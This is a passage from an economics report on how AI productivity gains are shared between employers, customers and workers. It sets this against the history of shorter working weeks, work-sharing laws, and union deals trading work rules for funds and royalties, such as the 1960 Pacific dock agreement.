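The labour share has fallen accordingly. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further fall. The bureau revises these figures, so the small difference between the second quarter and the third quarter's 53.0% means little. Measured as pay and benefits divided by all US income, workers' share was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

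While workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low, profit margins have reached a record 14.9% of GDP, according to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026). But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity growth behind those margins came from a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. The timing supports Daco, since the labour share had already been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Economists also disagree about how much weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income have each contributed to the labour share's long decline, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The national figures show that owners are currently getting most of the benefit of rising productivity,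 but not how much of the rise is due to AI.

Companies that supply AI equipment are being paid. Roytburg cites census data showing that net US imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, ran at $450 billion a year in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Most of that is investment in future services, so it is a better measure of what investors expect from AI than of what offices have already saved. How much AI vendors can eventually charge those offices depends on competition. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI might become a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, or might enrich the owners of a few winning companies (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

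Customers have seen little benefit so far. US prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, partly because of higher oil prices, and any savings from AI are too small to see in that total. A better test would compare the prices of services that rely heavily on AI, such as translation or bookkeeping, with the prices of those that do not.

### Layoffs and first jobs

Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts announced US layoffs, attributes 142,393 of those announced between January and November 2026 to AI, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). That is 160% more than a year earlier and about a fifth of all announced cuts. But total cuts fell 41% from the same months of 2025, to 692,510, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

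These numbers are based on what companies say about their plans. Blaming AI may be more flattering to a company than admitting that sales are weak, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported doubts that labour data support the claims. Some plans also span years. Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it could do much of that by not replacing people who leave. The monthly count of AI-attributed cuts also varies widely, rising from about 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November.

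Even taken at face value, 142,393 jobs are about 0.1% of US employment. In the wider job market, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Barr thought AI had displaced relatively few workers so far but was starting to substitute for younger, less experienced ones in some sectors.

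The evidence that employment has fallen among young workers is stronger than the evidence on layoffs, though the cause of the fall is disputed. Chen and colleagues summarise a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and others. It found that from late 2022 to mid-2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, while the number of older workers in those occupations grew.

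Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs they studied, and that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Their estimates imply that chatbot adoption explains at most 0.14 points of that fall. The rest could come from a weaker economy, or from firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If firms did stop hiring for that reason, young people are losing job opportunities before AI has produced the expected gains, and because they haven't been hired, they have no say in how those gains are divided.

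### Why has pay hardly moved?

One explanation is that there is little gain to share yet. Another is that employers or customers get the gain. A third is that workers take it themselves, as easier work. A union would have little to claim in the first case, a strong claim in the second, and easier work to protect in the third.

| Explanation | Output per hour at firms using AI | Their profits | Their prices | Effort workers report |
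|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little gain yet | Unchanged | Unchanged, or lower after paying for AI | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Employers keep the gain | Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Same or higher |
| Customers get the gain | Higher | Unchanged | Lower | Same or higher |
| Workers take it as easier work | Unchanged | Unchanged, or lower after paying for AI | Unchanged | Lower |

A small gain is the most likely explanation for the Danish data up to 2024. Time savings averaged 2.8% of hours, and some of the saved time went into work that AI created. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers reported, 35% involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, as METR's programmers did. Economists have seen similarly small early gains with other general-purpose technologies, where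 firms spend heavily on reorganising before output rises.

Some evidence suggests that employers get part of any gain from workplace AI. Most users spend the time they save on other tasks, which helps the firm if those tasks are worth doing. In the US diaries, the longer hours in places where a few employers dominate hiring also suggest that employers benefit. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut staff or payroll, so any benefit to them would have to come from more or better output.

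The evidence that workers have gained through easier work comes mostly from the Korean survey by Suh and Oh, in which time saved had almost no relation to extra output. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that workers may value a chatbot enough to accept unchanged pay. If so, workers might stay longer with employers who provide one, but staff turnover was no different at those workplaces. This is weak evidence against the idea, because 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so they did not need to stay with an employer to have one.

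Pay talks in Denmark are annual, and by the end of 2024 most of these workers had been through two rounds since ChatGPT came out, so a lack of chances to negotiate does not explain their flat pay. The gain could have been small, or workers could have hidden it. Workers can only ask for a share of a saving that they are willing to disclose, and somebody who finishes an hour early with a chatbot may prefer to keep quiet because the manager could fill the hour with more work.

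Company accounts cannot show whether AI has brought little gain or has made work easier, because output and profit would look the same either way. To find out, researchers would also have to ask workers how hard they work, or observe them. Accounts would show whether employers or customers are gaining, but Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial records only up to 2022. Once later records are available, researchers could match them to the existing surveys to see whether firms that encouraged chatbot use earned more per worker than similar firms that did not.

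## Did earlier mechanization shorten the working week?

The Danish records stop two years after ChatGPT came out, which is too soon to tell whether workers will eventually take part of the gain from AI as free time. Steam power, electricity and the assembly line have been around much longer. People in rich countries worked about half as many hours a year in 2000 as in 1870, so mechanization did shorten the working week over the long run. But much of the reduction came in short bursts, often decades after the machines were introduced, and workers took most of the gain as higher pay.

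### Hours and output since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, estimated weekly hours, days off and annual hours for 14 countries in Europe, North America and Australia.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
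| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Average of all 14 | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

The figures up to 1929 describe full-time workers. Those from 1950 onward include part-timers, whose numbers grew, so they exaggerate how far the full-time week has shrunk. *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing* (Hunt 1998) cites a calculation that the growth of part-time work accounts for all of the fall in French hours between 1983 and 1994, and for a quarter to a third of the German fall.

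Output per hour grew much faster than hours fell. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) uses rough averages of 2% a year for productivity growth and 0.4% a year for the fall in hours. At those rates, people have taken about a fifth of the growth as shorter hours and the rest as goods and services. Over a century, output per hour rises sevenfold, hours fall by a third and consumption per person rises almost fivefold. In the example office, where an AI tool raised productivity by 11.1%, a fifth of the gain would shorten the 40-hour week by about 50 minutes. Weekly pay could also rise by 8.8% if the whole gain went to the staff and the tool cost nothing.

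Economists explain the split by two opposing effects. When hourly pay rises, an hour off costs more in lost earnings, which is a reason to work longer. The worker is also richer and can afford more time off, which is a reason to work less. Boppart and Krusell show that falling hours fit a stable set of preferences in which the second effect slightly outweighs the first. The trend is therefore consistent with workers' choices, but this is weak evidence that they chose it, because a mill worker who faced a fixed timetable could only accept the hours or leave.

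The best-known forecast of shorter hours is the British economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to spread the remaining work. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when employers find ways to save labour faster than new uses for it appear, but called it a temporary phase.

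Boppart and Krusell judge that Keynes correctly predicted a fall in working hours but was far off on its size. By their one-fifth rule, living standards four to eight times higher would cut hours by 29% to 41%. That would shorten the average British week of 1929 from 47 hours to between 28 and 33. Full-time men in Britain still worked 42 hours a week in 2000, although longer holidays had helped cut annual hours by 27%.

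Keynes wrote that the forecast might fail because, although people can satisfy their absolute needs, their wish to have more than their neighbours may be insatiable. The essay's larger gap is that it deals in averages and leaves out how owners and workers divide the growth, which matters because workers can trade a raise for free time only if they get the raise.

### From the ten-hour day to the eight-hour day

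Early mechanization probably made people work longer. The economic historian Robert Whaples reports an estimate that annual hours in the United States rose by about 10% over the nineteenth century, as people left farms for jobs with fewer idle months. Mill owners who had paid for machinery wanted to run it as long as possible, and artificial light let them extend the working day in winter. Mill workers in Lowell, Massachusetts averaged about 74 hours a week when they began to campaign for shorter hours.

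In Britain, Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act 76 years later, in 1847. The Act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Many adult men also gained, though the Act didn't cover them, because a mill could not easily run without the women and teenagers. Some owners worked the women and teenagers in relays to keep the men working longer. Parliament closed that loophole in 1850 by fixing the times of day between which the protected workers could work, and in return allowed employers a slightly longer week.

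The nine-hour movement of the early 1870s relied on strikes during a boom. Engineers in Newcastle struck for about five months in 1871 and won a 54-hour week, and engineering and shipbuilding employers elsewhere soon granted the same. British hours then barely moved for forty years. Huberman and Minns put the average week at 56.6 hours in 1880 and 56.0 in 1913, though British workers were much better paid by then.

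American reformers turned to the states and got laws with little force. New Hampshire made ten hours the legal working day in 1847 and Pennsylvania followed in 1848, but both let an employer and a worker agree on any other length. Eight states passed eight-hour laws with the same exception after the Civil War. Massachusetts passed the first enforceable ten-hour law in 1874, for women only. On 1 May 1886, workers across the country struck for eight hours. According to Whaples, the strikes shortened the week for about 200,000 people, but the movement collapsed after a bomb killed policemen at a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square. Strikers had also disagreed about pay. Some insisted on ten hours' pay for eight hours' work, while others would have accepted eight hours' pay.

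The largest reduction came around the First World War. From 1913 to 1929, the average week in the 14 countries Huberman and Minns studied fell by 9.2 hours, from 57.0 to 47.8. It had fallen by 7.3 hours in the previous 43 years, and it fell by 8.9 in the next 61. Germany's new government decreed the eight-hour day in November 1918, during a revolution, and France legislated for it in April 1919. That year the founders of the International Labour Organization made the eight-hour day an international standard, though Britain and the United States never ratified the standard.

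In the United States, the First World War brought full employment and cut off immigration. The National War Labor Board, which settled disputes in war industries, usually awarded the eight-hour day when hours were at issue. But many blast-furnace crews in the steel industry worked 84 hours a week, and a strike in 1919 failed to change that. US Steel cut the shift from twelve hours to eight only in 1923, after pressure from President Harding and after Congress had restricted the immigration that supplied workers willing to accept twelve-hour shifts.

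### How the United States stopped at forty hours

Henry Ford gave his factory workers a five-day week in 1926, though they had no union to demand it. His company employed more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans who then worked a five-day week. Other employers doubted Ford's motive. Many accepted that tired workers produce less, but thought that cutting hours below about 48 a week would not raise productivity further.

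During the Depression, employers shortened hours to avoid layoffs. Kellogg's, the cereal company, introduced a six-hour day. The American Federation of Labor, then the main union federation, called for a thirty-hour week by law, and in 1933 the Senate passed Senator Hugo Black's thirty-hour bill by 53 votes to 30. President Roosevelt supported the idea at first but backed off, partly because the bill also banned imports made by people who worked more than thirty hours a week. His administration turned instead to industry codes, which set a week of forty hours or more for most of the workers they covered.

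The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 still governs American working hours. It sets no maximum, but it makes employers pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond the standard week, which has been forty hours since 1940. Hunt notes that the provision originally covered only about 20% of workers. The average week in manufacturing was already 37.6 hours in 1940, so the law did little to shorten it at the time. Wartime demand raised the average to about 44 hours by 1944 despite the premium, but it was back near 39 by 1947.

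Kellogg's went back to eight-hour shifts during the war. In 1946, 87% of the women and 71% of the men there voted to return to six hours. By 1957 most departments had chosen eight again, and the last one switched in 1985. Workers told the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt that they needed the money to buy things and keep up with the neighbours, much as Keynes had feared. Management also had reason to prefer long shifts, because health insurance costs the same for a worker on six hours as for one on eight.

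Unions occasionally announced new campaigns for a shorter week, but Whaples writes that most members did not want one. The average American worked 2,008 hours a year in 1950 and 1,878 in 2000, a fall of 6%, compared with 38% in Germany.

### Incomes, unions and law

In a 1995 survey by Whaples, more than 80% of economic historians agreed that economic growth and higher wages were the main reason hours in American manufacturing fell before the Depression. About two-thirds rejected the view that unions were the main cause.

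Incomes explain the total reduction in hours much better than its timing. In Huberman and Minns's data for 1870 to 1900, a man whose wage was 10% higher worked about 35 minutes (1%) less a week. At that rate, wages would have had to rise more than fivefold between 1913 and 1929 to shorten the week by 9.2 hours. Even by the one-fifth rule, output per hour would have had to grow 2.4 times in those 16 years. Neither wages nor output per hour grew nearly that much. Britain has the opposite problem, since wages rose for four decades before 1913 with almost no reduction in hours.

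Whaples (1990), in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919*, compared changes in hours across American cities and industries. The average manufacturing week fell from 57.3 hours in 1909 to 55.5 in 1914 and 51.3 in 1919. Whaples attributes about half of the wartime drop to the economic boom, which raised real wages by more than 18%. He attributes about a fifth to the loss of immigrants who would have worked long hours, about a seventh to the growth of unions, and much of the rest to electrification and legislation.

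That half is probably not a pure income effect. When Whaples compared cities in 1919, wages 1% higher went with hours only 0.05% to 0.13% shorter. At that rate, an 18% raise would take at most 1.3 hours off the week, less than a third of the 4.2-hour fall after 1914. The boom also made workers hard to replace, and employers who cannot fill vacancies have to offer better terms. In the bargaining formula, a shortage of labour raises the worker's outside option and lowers the firm's.

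Manfred Bienefeld's *Working Hours in British Industry* (1972) reaches a similar conclusion from a longer period. Normal hours in Britain fell in a few short spells, chiefly the early 1870s, 1919 to 1920, the late 1940s and the early 1960s, when unions were in a strong position and money wages were rising fast. Between those spells, workers mostly took their gains as pay. A union can usually reopen a pay claim the next year, but a shorter week is hard to win and equally hard for the employer to take back, so it makes sense for unions to ask for it when employers are weakest.

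The effect of unions is hard to separate from the effect of the tight labour markets that strengthen them. Whaples acknowledges that his estimate of one-seventh may be too high because unions grew partly because of the wartime labour shortage. It may also be too low, since it leaves out employers who cut hours to keep a union from forming.

Law mattered most where it covered people who could not bargain for themselves. In 1914, 90.1% of workers in Fall River, a Massachusetts textile city, had a working week of exactly 54 hours, the legal maximum for women. By 1919 the maximum was 48 hours, and 97.2% had a week of exactly that length. Elsewhere, American law often followed reductions in hours that the market had already brought about. After controlling for other influences, Whaples found that state limits made little difference to a city's average hours in 1919. He estimated that the awards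 of the National War Labor Board explain only about 3.4% of the decline.

European governments did more, probably in part because more people gained the vote. After Belgium introduced universal male suffrage in 1893, it passed a series of laws reducing the working week. Huberman and Minns estimate that the Dutch would have worked about two hours less a week in 1880 if as many people had voted there as in France, though the estimate is statistically weak. Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, also traces differences in hours before 1913 to each country's legal, labour and political history.

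The three explanations are largely compatible. Growth in output per hour made a shorter week affordable, a shortage of labour or a political upheaval let workers claim it, and law extended it to people without a union. A legal standard can also preserve shorter hours after the shortage has passed. Kellogg's six-hour day had no such protection and disappeared, while the forty-hour standard has lasted more than eighty years, though it has not been lowered in that time.

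### Why Americans now work longer than Europeans

In 1950 Americans worked fewer hours a year than Germans or the French. This reversed in the 1970s, mainly because Europeans took longer holidays. In 2000 Germans had 42.5 days of holiday and vacation and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that this difference explains 45% of the German-American gap in annual hours, while the shorter German week explains only about 5%. The rest reflects differences in who has a job. European governments require paid leave, but the United States has no national minimum. According to Our World in Data, American working time after 1940 also fell largely through vacations, sick days and earlier retirement.

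Huberman and Minns argue that the gap in working hours dates back to the nineteenth century. At the same income per head, which the United States reached in 1910 and France in 1950, the American working year was 30% longer. However, this compares America before the eight-hour day with France after it, so the difference may reflect the date as much as the country. They favour a geographical explanation, in which workers in thinly populated countries lived near their factories and did not mind coming in on more days, while Europeans with long journeys preferred extra days off. Habitable land per person in 1870 correlates strongly with annual hours in 2000 across their countries (0.68). But the correlation falls to 0.12 among the European countries alone, which suggests that it mostly reflects a difference between three or four former colonies and Europe, without explaining that difference.

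Unemployment insurance may have reinforced the habits on each side of the Atlantic. Germany's 1927 law paid benefits to people on short time, as did most of Europe. The American law of 1935 excluded them, so in a slump, laying off some workers made more sense for a firm than cutting everyone's hours. Huberman and Minns describe two companies that tried to share work in the early 1990s. Volkswagen's workers in Germany accepted a shorter week, but Bell Canada gave up within a year because its workers did not want one.

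A simpler explanation is the structure of bargaining. German unions bargain by sector, and Hunt reports that in the early 1990s union settlements covered about 90% of workers although only a third were members. American unions bargain company by company and represented 27.3% of non-farm workers in 1970 and 16.7% in 1995. An American employer that grants a 35-hour week at full pay therefore has higher costs than its rivals. Huberman and Minns also credit unions with shortening the European week after 1970, but their published coefficient for union membership is positive, which would mean longer hours.

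Other economists emphasise Europe's higher taxes, which make extra work less rewarding, or America's greater inequality, which gives workers more to gain by working their way up. Huberman and Minns conclude that policies on hours are hard to transfer from one continent to the other. In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) uses the history of New Zealand, also a former colony, to dispute both their method and their scepticism about government action.

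### Shorter hours as a cure for unemployment

From the late 1970s, European unions and governments wanted a shorter week for a new reason. Unemployment had risen, and they hoped work-sharing would bring it down.

West Germany's metalworkers' union, IG Metall, began campaigning in 1978 for a week below forty hours and won it after a long strike in 1984. The 38.5-hour week started in the metal and printing industries in 1985, and the union reached 35 hours in metalworking in 1995. The agreements usually spread each reduction over several years, while the union went on negotiating pay annually. Employers said that shorter hours made them less competitive abroad. In exchange for the reductions, they won the right to vary weekly hours around the agreed average if a plant's works council consented, but surveys found that few firms used this right.

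France relied on legislation. The government elected in 1981 wanted a 35-hour week within five years, and when employers and unions failed to agree, it cut the standard week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982, with weekly pay unchanged. The law also added a fifth week of paid holiday, and the government lowered the retirement age to 60. Hunt writes that all parties judged the measure a failure within a year, apparently because unemployment kept rising. A later government passed laws in 1998 and 2000 that cut the standard week to 35 hours, starting in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. It reduced employers' payroll charges to limit the cost to them.

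The argument that these cuts create jobs assumes that firms need a fixed amount of work. If 100 people work 36 hours instead of 40, the firm must hire 11 more to supply the same 4,000 hours. But if weekly pay stays the same, each hour costs 11% more, so the firm may produce less or buy machines instead.

Cutting standard hours can discourage hiring when staff already work overtime. Suppose a firm's staff work 44 hours a week at $30 an hour, with time and a half beyond 40, so each person costs $1,380 a week. If standard hours fall to 36 and the hourly wage does not change, the same 44 hours cost $1,440. An extra hour from an existing worker still costs $45. Because hiring someone has become more expensive and overtime has not, the firm has a reason to employ fewer people for longer hours.

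### Did the cuts create jobs?

*Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt 1999) estimated the effects of the German reductions by comparing industries that cut standard hours at different times. An earlier version found that from 1984 to 1989, each hour cut from the standard week raised employment by 0.3% to 0.7% and lowered total hours worked by 2% to 3%. Replacing every lost hour would have taken about 2.6% more workers, so at best firms replaced little more than a quarter of the lost hours. Together, the cuts in those years raised employment by at most 1.1%. Results for 1990 to 1994 were worse, and the published version concludes that the reductions may have lowered employment over the decade.

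For workers who kept their jobs, IG Metall and the printing union won more free time without giving up pay. Hunt (1996), in *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked to the Reductions*, found that hourly pay rose by 2% to 3% for each hour cut, relative to industries that kept their hours. That was enough to keep monthly earnings level with theirs. Actual hours in manufacturing fell almost as much as standard hours, so people did go home earlier instead of collecting more overtime. The rise in hourly pay also helps to explain why so few new jobs appeared.

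In France, a 1982 law cut the working week from 40 hours to 39. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), by Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz, compares people who worked 40 hours before the change with similar people who already worked 36 to 39 hours and were not affected by the law. The people on 40 hours were more likely to lose their jobs, and the estimated loss of employment was between 2% and 4%, which is large for a cut of one hour. The government had protected the monthly pay of minimum-wage workers, so each hour of their work became more expensive, and employers could not offset the cost by holding back raises.

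Official French estimates credit the 35-hour laws with about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002. But firms that shortened the week also received cuts in payroll charges, which make labour cheaper and could have created jobs on their own. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá's *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (2008) uses the two-year delay for small firms to separate the effect of the law from the state of the economy. It finds no effect on total employment. Large firms replaced more of their staff, and more people moved to small firms or took a second job, which suggests that some workers preferred more money to more free time.

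*The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions in Europe* (Cyprien Batut, Andrea Garnero and Alessandro Tondini, 2023) finds much the same across five national reforms between 1995 and 2007, including the French one. In the industries that the reforms affected most, hours fell and hourly pay rose, but employment did not increase. The most negative findings, on France in 1982, therefore look like an exception, but the reforms also do not seem to have created the jobs their designers hoped for.

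A shorter working week has let workers take part of the gain, since in most of these cases pay per hour rose and people got real time off. It has mostly failed to create jobs, and the more fully employers maintain weekly pay, the weaker the case for expecting new jobs. A union that promises its members both a share of the gain and new jobs is asking employers to pay for the hours lost and also for the people who replace them.

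The German and French cuts applied to whole industries or countries, whether or not a particular firm had just found a way to save hours. The office with the AI tool has found one, so a 36-hour week at the old pay would keep the labour cost of each piece of work the same as before the tool arrived. The firm would therefore have no reason to produce less or to hire anyone. A shorter week there could protect the ten jobs at risk, but it would not add any.

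## What did unions win in exchange for accepting new machines?

Some unions have accepted new machines in exchange for retirement money, royalties, guaranteed jobs or raises. Employers agreed to these terms where a union could keep a machine out, or make it pointless by insisting on the old crew. In the best-documented case, dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States gave up most of their work rules in 1960 for $29 million.

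### The Pacific docks in 1960

In the 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, largely set the pace of work in Pacific ports. Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, enforced a limit of 2,100 pounds on each sling load. Cargo that reached the pier on a pallet had to be moved to another pallet before it was loaded. Eight men were assigned to the hold at each hatch, and according to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, four of them commonly drank coffee and played cards while the other four worked.

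Bridges had reason to sell these rules, because trucks and railways were taking the coastal trade and union leaders feared that the government would step in if they refused to change, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). In 1957 the leaders informally decided to let employers buy out the members' "property rights" in the rules. The employers, organised in the Pacific Maritime Association, had offered since the early 1950s to share the gains from mechanization. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), the employers dropped that approach in 1960 and offered protection against lost work in return for freedom to change how the work was done. A fixed price also meant that they did not have to measure the gain. The association kept elaborate productivity records from 1960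 to 1963, but gave them up because it could not quantify everything that affects how fast a ship is loaded.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, reached on 18 October 1960, let employers end the double handling of pallets and set heavier loads wherever methods had changed. The minimum crew in the hold fell from eight to four, with extra men only for cargo that had to be moved by hand. If the union disputed the crew for a new method, the employer could use its own number until an arbitrator ruled. The agreement banned "speed-up" only in the sense of an onerous load on the individual worker, so higher output from machines or smaller crews did not count as speed-up.

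In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund, on top of $1.5 million from the 1959 contract. The yearly payment was about 5% of what they spent on longshore labour in 1960. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an unauthorised stoppage, so they were also paying for labour peace.

At least $11 million of the fund backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. If machines cut the average in a port to 120 hours over four weeks, each eligible longshoreman could claim pay for the missing 20 hours, or about $57 before deductions for other income. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a slump in trade, and if the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion. Much of the rest went to older workers. A longshoreman who retired with 25 years' service received $7,920, equal to about 2,800 hours of basic pay, on top of a pension.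 The agreement also barred layoffs caused by automation.

These benefits covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks. The fund excluded casual workers, whom employers hired when there were not enough registered ones, and partly registered longshoremen (later called Class B). It also excluded anyone who joined the industry afterwards, though they would work under the weaker rules for their whole careers. More than a third of the members who voted opposed the deal, and younger workers were its sharpest critics. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, objected that "this generation has no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited.

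### What the employers saved

Carlsson puts the savings to shippers and the industry at about $200 million over the contract, but gives no source. If the figure is right, the fund returned about 15 cents of each dollar saved. Keesling's figures for the whole coast can be used as a rough check.

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
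| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 1.10 | $5.31 | $4.85 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Handling the cargo of 1961 to mid-1966 at the 1960 rate of tons per hour would have taken about 24 million more hours of work. At each year's hourly cost, those hours would have cost about $130 million, so the fund returned about 22 cents of each dollar saved. Ships also spent less time in port, a saving that labour costs do not include and that could account for some of the difference between $130 million and $200 million.

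The longshoremen took a much larger share through pay. From 1960 to 1965, tons per hour rose 31% and labour cost per hour rose 29%, a pass-through of about 0.9. Some of the rise in labour cost would have come without any agreement, since US factory pay rose about 15% over the same years. Still, employers' labour cost per ton was almost as high in 1965 as before they bought out the rules. It fell sharply only after 1966, when containers arrived in large numbers.

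Most of the early gain seems to have come from changes to work rules rather than machines. Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), a book-length study of the agreement, credits much of it to smaller crews and heavier loads. Longshoremen wrote graffiti on the piers calling the new slings "Bridges loads". According to Air Freight News, the union complained that employers were raising workloads without mechanizing, and in 1963 Bridges demanded forklifts and other machinery. Employers had to supply them from 1965. The union had resisted machines for decades, but it now wanted them because it had given up the rules that made the work bearable without them.

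### Containers and the strike of 1971

Longshoremen hardly needed the earnings guarantee during the first contract because trade boomed, partly due to the Vietnam War, and hours worked rose. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left, and the union voted to pay each of the 10,000 full-time longshoremen $1,200. The next contract raised the employers' payments to $34.5 million over five years and the retirement sum to $13,000 but dropped the guarantee.

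The timing was bad because containers were spreading quickly. A container is a steel box that a crane lifts aboard whole, and a factory or inland warehouse can pack it without longshoremen. Container traffic on the coast grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Hours worked fell by 26% in the four years after 1966, the kind of loss the guarantee was meant to cover.

The ILWU struck on 1 July 1971. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974) calls it the longest longshore strike in the nation's history, with Pacific ports closed for 134 days. The main dispute was over whether ILWU members or Teamsters warehouse workers would pack and unpack containers. The settlement of February 1972 brought back a pay guarantee of 36 hours a week for fully registered workers and 18 for Class B, with the employers' liability set at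 $5.2 million a year. It also taxed containers packed within 50 miles of a port by anyone outside the ILWU, at $1 a ton. Freight forwarders who used Teamsters complained, and in May a federal judge struck the tax down. A federal board policing inflation had already cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42.

Even so, the Pacific union kept a larger share of its members than its Atlantic counterpart. AJOT, a transport trade paper, cites figures from the historian Lincoln Fairley showing that the number of registered longshoremen on the Pacific coast fell by 10% between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts it fell by 35%, from 27,998 to 18,197. Growth in Pacific trade may explain part of the difference. Carlsson blames the 1960 agreement for killing the port of San Francisco, but the port would probably have lost its traffic anyway, because Oakland,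 across the bay, had the storage space and rail lines that containers need.

### Royalties on coal, records and containers

A royalty ties the payment to the machine's output, so the payment can grow after the contract is signed. The United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis, accepted mechanization on that basis. Their 1950 agreement with the soft-coal operators set a royalty of 30 cents a ton, which rose to 40 cents in 1952. The money went into a fund for pensions and medical care. Because operators paid by the ton and not by the worker, replacing miners with machines did not reduce the fund's income. According to the Bureau of Mines, a miner produced 6.8 tons a day in 1950 and 12.8 in 1960, so a day's work brought the fund about $2 in 1950 and about $5 in 1960.

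Over the same decade the number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 to 169,000. The loss of customers to oil and gas explains only about a third of the fall, since mining the coal produced in 1960 at the 1950 rate of output per miner would still have taken roughly 335,000 people. The royalty did little for those who lost their jobs. The fund built ten hospitals in Appalachia in the mid-1950s, but in 1960 it withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and it gave up the hospitals soon afterwards.

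The American Federation of Musicians won a royalty meant to help musicians who were losing live work to records and radio. In August 1942 the union stopped its members from recording. Decca agreed in 1943 to pay the union a small sum on each record sold, and RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts. In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, and after another recording ban in 1948, the royalty went to an independent trustee. The musicians who made the records came to resent paying for other musicians' concerts, and in 1958 a group of them in Los Angeles formed a rival union.

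On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won a container royalty in 1960, a few weeks after the Pacific agreement. Arbitrators set it at up to $1 a ton on containers that the union's members had not packed or unpacked. The ILA won a second dollar in 1971, which now pays for health care, and a third in 1977. In 2011 the royalty paid out $211 million, or about $15,500 a worker, according to a bargaining summary by the employers' alliance, USMX (2013). The Pacific fund had made its last payment decades earlier. Employers argued that the royalty had become an entitlement with no remaining justification, and tried to cap or abolish it. The complaint was fair from the employers' side, since by then most of the workers they were compensating had never held the jobs that were lost.

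### A share of savings, a job for life and a yearly raise

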